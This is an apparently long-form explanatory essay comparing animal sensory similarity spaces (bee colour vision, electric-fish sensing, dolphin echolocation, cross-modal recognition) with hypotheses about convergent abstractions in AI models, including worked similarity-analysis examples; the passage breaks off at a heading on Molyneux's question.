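# What animal senses suggest about whether AI systems trained on different data share abstractions

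## The question and the terms it needs

What an animal can sense affects which things it treats as alike. Two flowers that look identical to a person can look different to a bee, whose eyes respond to ultraviolet light. A bat relying only on echoes may be unable to tell apart two boards that differ only in colour. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on, as it appears to that organism. Species with very different Umwelten still divide up their surroundings in some of the same ways. Many can distinguish small numbers of items from large ones, and many treat a solid object as something that moves as a unit and continues to exist when out of sight.

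Different AI systems also learn from different kinds of input, such as text, photographs, sound recordings or readings from scientific instruments. Each kind of input is a modality, and so are vision, touch and the electric sense of some fish. This parallel suggests an argument from animals to machines. Animals with different senses have different similarity spaces, but some higher-level categories recur across species. AI systems with different inputs may therefore differ in detail and still share abstractions.

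Three terms in that argument need definitions. A similarity space is an arrangement of things in which the distance between two things represents how different they are to a given animal or model. A category is a set of things that an animal or model treats alike for some purpose, even if it can tell them apart. For example, a dog that chases anything small and fast can still distinguish a rabbit from a cat. An abstraction is a summary that drops most detail and keeps what helps to predict or act on other parts of the world. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of the theory, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs the cat's position and direction of movement, but not the motion of each hair.

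The inference from animals to AI systems is an analogy, and it holds only if whatever makes categories recur among animals also operates in machines. Structure in the world would meet this condition, since machines learn from records of the same world. But two species may also share a category because they inherited it from a common ancestor, and no AI system descends from that ancestor. Common descent is therefore a confound, meaning another cause that would produce the same observation. Machines have a different confound, which is that two models may agree simply because people trained both on much the same data.

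Much of the interest in the question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People think about what they want using concepts such as families and trees, but a neural network contains only numbers. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) described the problem as translating between human concepts and those of other systems, including biological ones. If a person and a model share an abstraction, a researcher can look for the model's version, work out what it represents and match that to the human concept. AISafety.info's introductory page, *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, suggests that controlling an advanced system might come down to finding the right abstractions inside it and forming a goal from them. However, it considers any specific conception of value, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, unlikely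 to be an abstraction that other minds would find for themselves. One reader of Wentworth's post proposed looking at animals, and asked whether fish and dolphins form the same abstractions. Evidence from animals is mostly about number and solid objects, so it would not resolve the doubt about values.

### An innate spacing of qualities

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that a learner needs a similarity space for induction, the step from past cases to new ones. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will later respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The reward alone cannot explain this, because the ellipse and the triangle both differ from the circle in shape and colour. The animal must already treat the ellipse as more similar to the circle. Without "some such prior spacing of qualities", Quine argued, no creature could acquire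 a habit, since all stimuli would be "equally alike and equally different". Some of this spacing must be innate, because an animal would need a standard of similarity to learn its first one.

An innate spacing might be a bad guide to nature. Quine thought it was presumably a product of natural selection in so far as it fits nature's regularities and helps an animal predict reasonably well. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would leave few descendants.

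This explanation is compatible with both observations about animals. Selection fits each species' spacing to the regularities that matter for its own way of life, which differ between a bat and a bee. A few regularities, such as solid things blocking one another, matter to almost anything that moves. Quine's account does not settle how many regularities are that general.

Quine also thought that standards of similarity change as a person grows up, and that science eventually replaces the animal sense of similarity with one in which things are alike to the degree that they are interchangeable in the workings of the world. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it does not depend on humans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the chemical elements as the usual example. A category that many species share could roughly match a natural kind, or it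 could only be useful to creatures of a certain size that have to find food and avoid being eaten.

### Two hypotheses about AI models

Researchers have put forward two general claims about what AI models will share, and both rest on the idea of a representation. A representation is the internal pattern that a system produces for an input: neural activity in a brain, or a vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a model. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it as a function *f* that assigns a vector to each input. The similarity of two inputs *x* and *y* is then

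*K*(*x*, *y*) = ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩,

the inner product of their vectors, which one gets by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The values of *K* for all pairs of inputs describe the model's similarity space. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems agree on which inputs are similar to which. It does not require that the tenth number in one model's vectors have anything to do with the tenth number in another's.

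The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the claim that capable models trained on different data and modalities converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues treat a photograph and its caption as two projections of the same underlying events, and expect models that learn well enough from either to represent those events. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things.

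Huh and colleagues caution that systems with different sensors may hold different information, which may limit how far their representations can converge. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. This limit is important for the comparison with animals. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging on.

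Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. The first is that the world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information relevant to things far away from that system. The second is that humans use these summaries as their everyday concepts. The third is that a wide variety of other minds will come to use approximately the same ones. The standard example is a gas. To predict its effect on a larger system, one usually needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the positions of individual molecules.

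In replies to readers, Wentworth clarified the claim in two ways that affect what evidence from animals can show. He does not expect every mind to use every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island who have never seen snow will have no concept of it, and by the same reasoning an animal without colour vision is not a counterexample. He denies that two minds could have notions of snow that are arbitrarily close and yet different. He also holds that the hypothesis concerns the structures a system uses internally, so two systems could make the same predictions and take the same actions without confirming it. Most evidence about animal categories is about behaviour, so it bears on the hypothesis only indirectly.

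*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a more cautious proposal based on the biological idea of convergence, in which similar traits evolve independently. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape because both have to move fast through water. The paper points out that this shape also depends on having a spine, and that squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like it. For AI models, convergence means growing alignment between systems that started out different, and the paper proposes that it happens when learners face similar pressures and environments. It predicts that agents that rely on vision will learn different abstractions from agents that rely on sonar, but that nearly all agents will learn abstractions for bodies in space and arithmetic. That is close to the argument from animals. The proposal differs from Wentworth's over the cause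 of convergence, since learners under similar pressures could agree even where there is no single best summary of the world.

### Comparing two similarity spaces

A bat's brain and a person's share no neurons, and an image model and a language model share no units, so their responses can't be matched unit by unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method that compares the relations between responses instead. A researcher presents the same items to both systems, measures how different each system's responses are for every pair of items, and then correlates the two sets of differences. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), each set of differences shows which distinctions a system emphasises and de-emphasises.

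The differences can also come from behaviour. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a British research institute, lists explicit judgments, confusion frequencies and reaction times as alternatives to brain recordings. The last two suit animals, which cannot answer questions. In people, measures from the brain and from behaviour agree at least in part. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that people tend to judge two objects similar when the objects evoke similar activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that handles a late stage of vision.

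A small invented case shows what the method can and cannot detect. Four objects, a, b, c and d, make six pairs. Suppose an experimenter ranks the pairs for three species, from the closest (1) to the furthest apart (6):

| Pair | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cd | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| ac | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ad | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| bc | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| bd | 6 | 3 | 6 |

For species A and B the two closest pairs are ab and cd, so both species form the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, but their similarity spaces agree much less well. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and *n* is the number of pairs. The squared differences between A and B add up to 22, which gives 1 − 132/210, or about 0.37. The four pairs that cross the groups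 account for most of this total, because B ranks them in exactly the reverse of A's order. This is the lowest correlation possible for two species that both form these groups.

Species C groups the objects differently, with a, b and c close together and d on its own, yet its rank correlation with species A is 0.71, almost twice B's. Claiming that two species share categories is therefore different from claiming that they share a similarity space, and a single correlation can mislead about either.

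With more objects, the order of similarities within each group can also match or fail to match. Coarse structure is agreement on the broad groups, and fine structure is agreement on the order within them. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, measured both in brains. They showed the same 92 pictures to two monkeys and four people, recording from 674 single neurons in the monkeys and scanning the people with functional MRI. In both species the responses fell into animate and inanimate clusters, with faces and bodies as subclusters of the animate one, even though the analysis was not given these categories in advance.

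Over all pairs of pictures, the correlation between monkey and human dissimilarities was 0.49. It was 0.51 among animate things, though some of that may reflect the split between faces and bodies, and only 0.20 among inanimate ones. The amount of agreement can depend heavily on the level of comparison. Both species placed human faces firmly in the face cluster, but among those faces the correlation was −0.05, effectively zero. That comparison used only twelve pictures and could have missed a weak match. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that each species has a special way of representing the faces of its own kind. Monkeys and people are fairly close relatives with similar eyes, so none of these results test what happens when the senses differ.

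## How different senses make different things seem alike

### From light to a judgement of similarity

The monkeys and people in that experiment had much the same receptors. Animals with different receptors get different data from the same scene, and every later judgement of similarity starts from those data. The honeybee is the best-studied example outside the primates. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) divides the path from light to choice into four stages. Receptors in the eye absorb light, nerve cells combine and subtract the receptors' signals, the brain compares the results for two stimuli to estimate how similar they are, and the bee chooses according to that estimate.

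A receptor discards information at the very first stage. It absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, but once it has absorbed a photon its response is the same whatever the wavelength. A weak light at a wavelength it absorbs well can therefore have the same effect as a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs badly. Christenson, Mousavi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals*, write the amount of light that a receptor captures as

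*Q* = ∫ *S*(*λ*) *I*(*λ*) d*λ*,

where *I*(*λ*) is the intensity of the light at wavelength *λ* and *S*(*λ*) is the receptor's sensitivity there. An animal with *n* types of receptor thus reduces a whole spectrum to *n* numbers. For colour vision, mice have two types, people and honeybees have three, and zebrafish and fruit flies have four.

Two physically different spectra that produce the same *n* numbers are metamers for that animal, which means it cannot tell them apart. To a person, a mixture of red and green light looks identical to pure yellow light, because both excite each of the three types of cone cell by the same amount. Colour screens rely on this to show many colours with three light sources. Bees have their own metamers, as Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues describe. In experiments from the 1950s, Karl Daumer mixed two lights that look blue and yellow to people, and found a single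 intermediate colour that bees could not distinguish from the mixture.

Later stages of processing cannot separate metamers, but they can change how similar all other stimuli seem. Christenson and colleagues point out that the number of receptor types sets only the maximum number of dimensions in an animal's colour space. Neural processing then distorts that space, so two colours that produce similar receptor responses may look very different to the animal.

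### Three petals and two eyes

An invented example shows how changing the receptors changes which things seem alike. Suppose four numbers describe how much ultraviolet, blue, green and red light a petal reflects. Biologists sort real flowers in much this way, and *Evolution of UV reflection in bee‐ and bird‐pollinated flowers* (2025) uses the same four bands, each about 100 nanometres wide, from 300 to 700 nanometres. The three petals are X = (8, 2, 5, 5), Y = (1, 2, 5, 5) and Z = (8, 2, 5, 1). X and Y differ only in ultraviolet, and X and Z only in red.

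One eye reads blue, green and red, as a human eye roughly does. Another reads ultraviolet, blue and green, like a bee's. Taking the straight-line distance between two petals as their dissimilarity gives these values:

| Pair | All four bands | Blue, green, red | Ultraviolet, blue, green |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| X and Z | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Y and Z | 8.1 | 4 | 7 |

The eye without ultraviolet receives (2, 5, 5) from both X and Y, so X and Y are metamers for that eye. The eye without red receives (8, 2, 5) from both X and Z. X's nearest neighbour is therefore Y for the first animal and Z for the second.

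Two animals with the same receptors can also differ in what seems alike to them if they weight the signals differently. For an animal that senses all four bands and weights them equally, Z is the nearest neighbour of X, at a distance of 4. For an animal that senses the same bands but counts differences in red double, the nearest neighbour is Y, because the distance between X and Z rises to 8 while the distance between X and Y stays at 7.

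Rescaling can correct a difference in weighting, but it cannot recover missing information. Halving the second animal's red values would bring its similarity space into line with the first animal's. No correction would do this for the eye without ultraviolet, because its reading is (2, 5, 5) whether the missing value was 8 or 1. Similarly, two AI models that weight the same information differently may need only rescaling to agree, whereas missing information is the limit that Huh and colleagues placed on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

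An animal can recover information it doesn't sense only if something it does sense varies along with it. If every petal that reflected a lot of ultraviolet were also slightly greener, an animal without ultraviolet receptors could learn to use the green as a sign of ultraviolet. Some real flowers offer such cues. *Bees, flowers and UV* (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025) reports that in yellow flowers with an ultraviolet pattern, slight differences in visible colour often accompany the pattern. White flowers pollinated by bees absorb ultraviolet strongly, so a person who knows what pollinates a white flower can make a good guess about how much ultraviolet it reflects without being able to see it.

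Changes in the light can also help distinguish surfaces. Two that match under one lamp may differ under another, because the new light alters how much each part of the spectrum contributes to a receptor's total. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (2024) reports that people can distinguish most of the pairs that match under a single light because natural light varies with direction. It also suggests that someone who lacks one type of cone might recover the missing dimension by combining signals from different moments. This works only for wavelengths that the remaining receptors absorb, so no change in daylight would reveal ultraviolet to an eye whose receptors don't absorb it. *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision* also notes that metamers of the kind used in colour-matching experiments are rare in natural images. The larger differences between species therefore probably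 come from parts of the spectrum that one of them does not sense.

### What bees and people each miss

The honeybee has three types of photoreceptor, which respond most strongly to ultraviolet (344 nanometres), blue (436 nanometres) and green (544 nanometres) light. Bees and people both see blue and green, but only bees see ultraviolet, and they are much less sensitive to red than people are.

The red poppy, *Papaver rhoeas*, is close to a real case of petals X and Y. Lunau and colleagues report that its petals absorb ultraviolet in the eastern Mediterranean, where beetles that can see red pollinate it, and reflect ultraviolet in the western Mediterranean, where those beetles are absent and bees pollinate it. The petals look red to people in both places. A western petal strongly excites a bee's ultraviolet receptors, but an eastern one should look black to a bee, as red flowers that don't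 reflect ultraviolet generally do.

Flowers that look different to people can also belong to the same colour category for bees. Deadly nightshade flowers look dark brown to a person and western poppies look red, yet Lunau and colleagues put them in the same bee colour category because both mainly excite the ultraviolet receptors. The two flowers are not necessarily metamers, since a bee may still be able to distinguish colours within a category. *FReD* (Arnold, Faruq and colleagues, 2010), which introduced a database of flower colours, describes white clover as appearing blue-green to bees.

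Lunau and colleagues argue that bees do not process ultraviolet separately when they see colours, contrary to popular accounts, which often treat ultraviolet markings as a private signal to insects. Ultraviolet is one of three inputs to bees' colour vision, just as red is for people, so adding it changes how all the colours are arranged rather than adding a layer to the human arrangement.

A bee's colour space suits its way of life, as Quine's account would predict. *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees* (2022) reports that modelling based on petal measurements has found flower colours easier for bees to tell apart than for primates. However, this may be mostly because flowers adapted to bees. Bees have the same basic receptors as wasps and other related insects, and the paper finds little evidence that bees' colour vision and flower colours evolved in response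 to each other. A good fit between an animal's similarity space and its surroundings therefore does not always show that selection shaped the animal to match them.

### What an electric sense registers

Bees and people both use light, but the elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which lives in murky African rivers, finds food at night mainly with an electric sense. An organ near its tail emits short, weak pulses that each create an electric field around its body, and receptors in its skin detect how nearby objects distort that field. An object that conducts well draws the field lines together and strengthens the pulse at the nearest patch of skin, while a non-conductor spreads the lines apart and weakens it (Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera, 2023, *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*). The sense works best within about one body length and can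 convey an object's position, distance and size.

An electric fish can also sense two properties that eyes do not register: resistance, which is how strongly an object opposes an electric current, and capacitance, which is its ability to store charge. Rocks are purely resistive and change only the strength of the fish's electric pulse, while animals and plants also have capacitance and so change its shape as well. This gives the fish a direct electrical clue to whether something is living, which a person would have to judge from its appearance or movement.

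The electric sense, in turn, misses things that are obvious to the eye. Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017), in *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, made spheres, crosses and blocks from red-dyed agarose, a jelly about as conductive as the tank water. The fish could see these objects, but their electric sense could not distinguish a sphere or a cross from the water around it.

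In *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish Suggests Color Perception* (2018), Gottwald, Singh and colleagues tested which objects weakly electric fish treat as alike. They recorded how insect larvae, fish, plants and artificial objects altered the fish's electric pulse, then divided the change in the pulse's shape by the change in its strength to get a ratio they call electric colour. Strength alone varied with an object's size and distance, but the ratio stayed nearly constant for each type of object. Fish, electric fish, water plants and insect larvae each had a characteristic ratio. Midge larvae, the main food of the elephantnose fish, had a different ratio from the other larvae.

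The researchers then offered five fish real midge larvae and small artificial objects. The objects included capacitors with the electric colour of midge larvae, and resistors whose weak capacitance gave them the electric colour of the other insect larvae. The fish took 93 to 100 per cent of the real midge larvae, 60 to 75 per cent of the capacitors and 25 to 38 per cent of the resistors. They took none of the plastic or carbon particles, which changed only the strength of the pulse. The fish treated the capacitors more like midge larvae than like resistors, although to a person a capacitor looks much more like a resistor than like a larva.

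The fish took real midge larvae more often than capacitors, so a capacitor is not a perfect metamer for a larva. Gottwald and colleagues suggest that smell, or the weak electric signals that living larvae give off, explains the difference. In another test, with items buried in sand, the fish sometimes took plant stems by mistake, but only at sizes and depths for which the stems' electric colour in the recordings was close to that of midge larvae.

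The ratio is also a simple abstraction that leaves out size and distance and keeps what helps the fish decide whether to eat something. Unlike the missing information in the petal example, size and distance are still available to the fish from other features of the distorted field.

### The same information, weighted differently

Experience and viewing conditions can change which things seem alike, even to a single animal. From far away, bees detect flowers using only their green receptors, which makes them effectively colour-blind. They switch to colour vision once a flower fills about five degrees of their view. Two flowers that differ only in blue or ultraviolet would look alike to a bee from far away but different close up.

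Garcia, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Changing How Biologists View Flowers*, examined the effect of learning. A South African orchid that offers no nectar attracts bees by imitating the colour of a flower that does. From measurements of both flowers and of how well honeybees discriminate colours, Garcia and colleagues calculated how often a bee would tell the two apart. An experienced bee could often do so, but one that had learned the rewarding flower without a similar alternative would frequently confuse them. Bees also judge colours less precisely when they compare one with a memory of another, though the receptors are the same in all these cases.

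Species also weight cues differently. Pigeons have excellent eyesight, but their ability to recognize an object falls off more steeply than a person's as it turns away from the view they learned. Blaser and Heyser (2015) report in *Spontaneous object recognition* that training with a wider range of examples improves the pigeons' performance, so at least part of the difference comes from what they have learned. European starlings judge which melodies are alike by how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies, not by absolute pitch or timbre, as Templeton (2016) reports in *Name that tune*. A researcher who arranged melodies by pitch could therefore mistake the starlings' own ordering for confusion. *Divergent processing strategies for auditory sequence recognition in humans and zebra finches* similarly warns that categories such as pitch and timbre do not carry over neatly from one species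 to another.

### Dolphins, chimpanzees and people

Animals with different senses and habitats may still perceive the same things as similar through a sense they share. Bottlenose dolphins live in water, find their way largely by echoes, and have poorer eyesight than primates and very limited colour vision. In *How dolphins see the world*, Tomonaga, Uwano and Saito (2014) asked whether dolphins nevertheless see shapes as chimpanzees and people do.

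The researchers used nine simple forms, including a circle, a triangle, a rectangle and the letters D, H, U and X, which make 36 pairs. They built the forms 20 centimetres wide from yellow plastic tubing for three dolphins, and tested the dolphins in air at the side of a pool. A dolphin touched a sample, the trainer removed it, and the dolphin had to pick the same form from a pair. Seven chimpanzees did a similar task with photographs on a touchscreen. Twenty people instead marked on a line how similar the two forms in each printed pair looked.

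Tomonaga and colleagues measured how similar two shapes were to the animals by how often the animals confused them. The more often a dolphin chose a D after seeing a circle, for example, the closer the two shapes counted as being. The researchers then applied multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible.

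The three maps had much in common. Dolphins and chimpanzees both grouped the circle, the D and the rectangle, and both put the U near the H. People also placed the circle close to the D. Chimpanzees grouped the X with the open-ended U and H, but dolphins did not. The species gave different weight to some features. Curves made forms look more alike to people than to dolphins, open ends influenced chimpanzees most, and sharp angles mattered less to people than to the other two species. The researchers found no significant difference between species for four of the seven features they compared.

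Across all the pairs, dissimilarities correlated at 0.67 between dolphins and chimpanzees, 0.47 between chimpanzees and people, and 0.38 between dolphins and people. Tomonaga and colleagues conclude that the three species perceive the world in fundamentally similar ways. This is a strong conclusion given the correlation of 0.38, which means that the human ratings account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the dolphins' scores. But noise probably lowers that correlation. The individual dolphins' scores correlated with one another at only 0.40 to 0.52, and one dolphin completed far fewer trials than the other two.

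Differences in method may also have reduced the animals' agreement with people. In earlier work, people produced somewhat different patterns when they matched forms than when they rated them. The printed forms shown to people were also much smaller, filling about 3 degrees of view compared with 8 to 10 for the animals, and small figures tend to draw attention to overall shape. The chimpanzees agreed more with the dolphins, who had done nearly the same task, than with people, even though chimpanzees are much more closely related to people.

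The study limits the claim that animals with different senses have different similarity spaces. A species can live in water and rely heavily on sonar and still group visible shapes much as a primate does. But all three species could see every relevant feature in this test, so they could differ only in how they weighted those features. The forms were all the same yellow, so poor colour vision did not matter. The tubing was about 1.4 degrees thick from a metre away, and a dolphin can resolve details of about 0.2 degrees.

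All three species also used vision, and as mammals they may have inherited similar ways of processing shapes from a common ancestor. Tomonaga and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Donald Blough that extends the comparison beyond mammals. In it, measures of how different letters look to pigeons and to people correlated at 0.68. But pigeons are also vertebrates that rely on their eyes, so common ancestry or the shared use of vision could still explain the similarity. The dolphin study also didn't test whether a circle and a D seem similar to a dolphin when it perceives them by echo.

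## Recognising one object through two senses

In a cross-modal recognition test, an animal learns an object through one sense and must then pick it out through another. If a dolphin that has heard only the echoes of a shape can choose the same shape by sight, it has carried some information about the shape from hearing to sight. The Irish philosopher William Molyneux raised a similar question about people in 1688. He asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight.

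An animal can also pass such a test by simple association. People can picture a rose when they smell one, but only because they have seen and smelled roses at the same time. Harley and DeLong use this example in their 2008 review, *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin*, to explain why a dolphin must not have seen and echolocated a test object together before the test. Such paired experience would let it learn which echo goes with which appearance, even if it perceived nothing in common between them. Experimenters can fairly easily prevent paired experience of the test objects, but finding an animal with no paired experience of anything is much harder.

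### Dolphins matching echoes to sights

Dolphin echolocation does not work in air, so an experimenter can limit a dolphin to sight by holding an object above the water. Putting the object underwater behind a screen that blocks light but lets sound through limits the dolphin to echolocation. A dolphin that matches one echo to another may only be comparing sounds, but it cannot match an object it sees in air to one it echolocates underwater that way, because the object in air gives it no echo.

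Adam Pack and Louis Herman tested a young female dolphin named Elele with shapes built from plastic pipes and fittings. The shapes had roughly equal surface areas so that the overall strength of the echo would not identify them. In their first study, published in 1995, Elele matched eight pairs of shapes between echolocation and vision. In *Dolphins can immediately recognize complex shapes across the senses of echolocation and vision* (1996), Pack and Herman rearranged the shapes into 25 new pairs and counted only the first two trials with each pair. Elele chose correctly on 49 of 50 trials from echo to sight and on 44 of 50 from sight to echo, when guessing would have given about 25.

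Counting only the first trials rules out gradual learning about each new pair. But Elele had already met the shapes through both senses in the earlier study, so she could have remembered which echo went with which appearance. Her results with unfamiliar shapes were weaker. Harley and DeLong report that when she had not practised matching the objects within a single sense, she beat chance on only two of four pairs. Her accuracy rose with experience, which could mean that she learned associations or that she came to represent each object's features better.

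In 2003 Heidi Harley and two colleagues used rewards to separate these explanations. They gave an adult male, Toby, 18 sets of three unfamiliar junk objects. Toby sensed one object by sight or echolocation and, after a delay, chose among all three using the other sense. In most sets he earned a fish for choosing the identical object. In six sets, however, the researchers paired two of the objects with each other, so that after a corkscrew, for example, he had to choose a pumpkin, and after the pumpkin, the corkscrew.

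If Toby had only been learning associations, he should have learned the swaps as easily as the true matches. Instead, he chose the identical object on 498 of 672 swap trials (74 per cent) and the rewarded object on only 90 (13 per cent). Guessing would have given 33 per cent for each. The other sets may have taught him a general rule of choosing the same thing, but he could follow that rule only if he could tell which object was the same.

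Matching across senses was still less accurate than matching within one. Harley and DeLong put Toby's average accuracy at 93 per cent when he used echolocation throughout and 82 per cent when he used vision throughout. It was 79 per cent when he went from echolocation to vision and 65 per cent when he went from vision to echolocation. They suggest that a feature that stands out in one sense may be faint or absent in the other, as an object's material often is in vision. Elele did about equally well in both directions, perhaps because all her objects were made of plastic pipe.

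Each of these results comes from a single dolphin. In *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals*, Bauer, Cook and Harley (2020) warn that laboratory studies of marine mammals often have only one or two subjects, and they expect conclusions to change as researchers test more animals.

### An electric fish and a bumblebee

Fish and insects can pass similar tests with much smaller brains. In 2016 Sarah Schumacher and colleagues published experiments on the elephantnose fish, which recognises nearby objects mainly by its electric sense. According to *Small brain*, a University of Bonn press release (Seiler, 2016), ten fish learned to swim towards either a sphere or a cuboid for a reward of insect larvae. The researchers tested the electric sense alone in complete darkness, and vision alone with objects that had the same electrical properties as the water.

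Fish trained with either sense could tell the objects apart with the other, although they had never sensed those objects that way before. The researchers described the behaviour of the ten fish as nearly identical. These fish have no cerebral cortex, so the ability does not depend on one.

In their later experiment with agarose objects, Schumacher and colleagues trained five fish with both senses available. All five then chose correctly more than 93 per cent of the time by the electric sense alone, but three performed at chance by vision alone. The researchers cut the nerve connection to the electric organ in two of those three fish, and with no further training the two scored 80 and 82 per cent by sight. They had therefore learned what the objects looked like, but while their electric sense was working, it detected only water in front of them, and this overrode what they saw. An animal can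 thus fail a cross-modal test even when it has usable information from the second sense.

Bumblebees can transfer what they learn between sight and touch. *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, 2020) describes bees trained to distinguish cubes from spheres, with one shape holding sugar water and the other bitter quinine. Some bees learned by touch in darkness, and others by sight, with a barrier that kept them from touching the objects. Bees in both groups could then tell the shapes apart using only the other sense. Solvi and colleagues conclude that bees must have internal representations that do not belong to any one sense.

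That conclusion leaves open how much of the object the bees represent. Ludwig Huber, a zoologist in Vienna who studies cross-modal abilities, told Scientific American that the experiment shows that the bees transferred a feature they had identified. A cube has edges and a sphere does not, so a bee could succeed by remembering only whether the sweet object had edges. A test with only two shapes cannot distinguish this from remembering a whole cube.

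Bumblebees also fail to transfer some patterns between senses. In *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, Harrap, Lawson and colleagues (2019) built artificial flowers with either a heated circle around the edge or a heated bar across the centre (about 33°C, against 25°C elsewhere). Bees learned which pattern came with sugar water and were then tested on unheated flowers with the same patterns drawn in black ink. Other bees were trained on the ink patterns and tested on the heated ones. Each direction had 12 bees trained on each pattern and 12 controls, and the bees showed no transfer in either direction.

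The failure is informative because the two kinds of pattern often coincide in nature, where dark parts of a flower warm up more in the sun. These bees had never visited a real flower, so they had no chance to learn the connection. Yet in an earlier experiment, described in *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bumblebees did transfer a pattern from smell to sight. After learning a cross-shaped arrangement of scent, they preferred a visible cross to a visible circle. The paper considers whether the bees traced out the whole scent pattern, as a person might run a finger around an unseen object, but their behaviour during training did not fit that explanation. Whether a bee treats two patterns with the same spatial layout as the same seems to depend on which senses are involved.

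### What survives the change of sense

Pack and Herman believe that a dolphin perceives an object's whole shape from its echoes. Harley and DeLong are more doubtful. When a dolphin has only two or three objects to choose from, one angle or an unusual amount of material in one place may be enough to identify the right one.

Harley, Fellner and Losch (2013), in *Dolphin Echolocation Is Not Seeing with Sound*, tried to isolate shape by building all three objects in a set from the same plastic parts, so that only the arrangement differed. A dolphin wearing eyecups had to match these objects by echo alone. It averaged 45 per cent correct over 12 sets, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. By sight it scored 67 per cent on the same objects. Poor echolocation in general doesn't explain the low score, because the dolphin scored 81 per cent by echo on junk objects that also differed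 in size and material.

This dolphin used only one sense at a time, so moving between senses cannot explain its poor score. Echolocation seems to have given it little information about shape. Elele did much better, but her shapes were built from pipes of various sizes and types, which may have given her cues beyond their overall arrangement.

Material can also determine whether a dolphin gets any useful information about an object's shape from its echoes. In *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation*, Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues (2021) tested whether a male named Ginsan could recognise by sight objects he had examined by echolocation. They changed only the objects' material, not their shape, size or position. Ginsan matched air-filled pipes with 92.7 per cent accuracy. With pipes wrapped in soft foam he scored 88.5 per cent, choosing from four objects. With water-filled pipes he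 scored only 62.5 per cent when choosing from two, and with rows of foam balls he scored 58.3 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Computer simulations suggested why. Air inside a pipe reflects most of a dolphin's click. Water lets most of it through, so the simulated echo from the water-filled pipe was 14 decibels weaker. The foam balls scattered the sound in many directions. The shapes were the same in every case, but the echoes did not always carry enough information for Ginsan to match them.

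People show a similar limit. In *Object recognition via echoes*, Teng, Danforth and colleagues (2024) tested five blind people who were experts at echolocating with tongue clicks and 13 blindfolded sighted people. Each participant echolocated an object on a table without touching it, then felt two objects and said which one they had echolocated. One set had 16 everyday objects, such as a mug and a roll of tape. The other had 16 toy-brick constructions of the same weight, material and volume, which differed only in shape.

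With everyday objects, the blind group averaged 61.7 per cent and the sighted group 57.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With the brick shapes, the blind group averaged 56.7 per cent, still above chance, but the sighted group's average of 54.4 per cent was not reliably above chance. The transfer was real but weak, and the experiment did not establish that experts were better than beginners.

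To find out how much detail such scores represent, Teng and colleagues showed 22 other sighted people blurred pictures of the brick shapes, each for a fifth of a second, and then had them identify the shapes by touch. They averaged 86 per cent correct with the least blur and 59 per cent with the most. The researchers used 62.5 per cent as a benchmark because it was the lowest score at which one person's result would be reliably above chance. Participants reached it when the blur had a standard deviation of about 2.5 degrees, on pictures only 6 to 8 degrees across. The blind group's average on the brick shapes was below this benchmark, so a typical echolocator probably had even less detail to work with.

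Echoes convey position more precisely than shape. Teng and colleagues had earlier found that people could locate things by echo to within as little as 1.5 degrees. By their rough conversion, that is a visual acuity of about 0.33, compared with 0.2 for recognising the brick shapes.

Colour cannot transfer from sight to echolocation or touch, because only sight detects it. Echolocation can also detect some differences in material that sight cannot. For example, dolphins can use echoes to distinguish cylinders that look the same from outside but have walls that differ in thickness by less than a millimetre. Shape, size and position are more likely to transfer because they affect light, sound and touch, but both senses must still detect them in enough detail.

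### Molyneux's question

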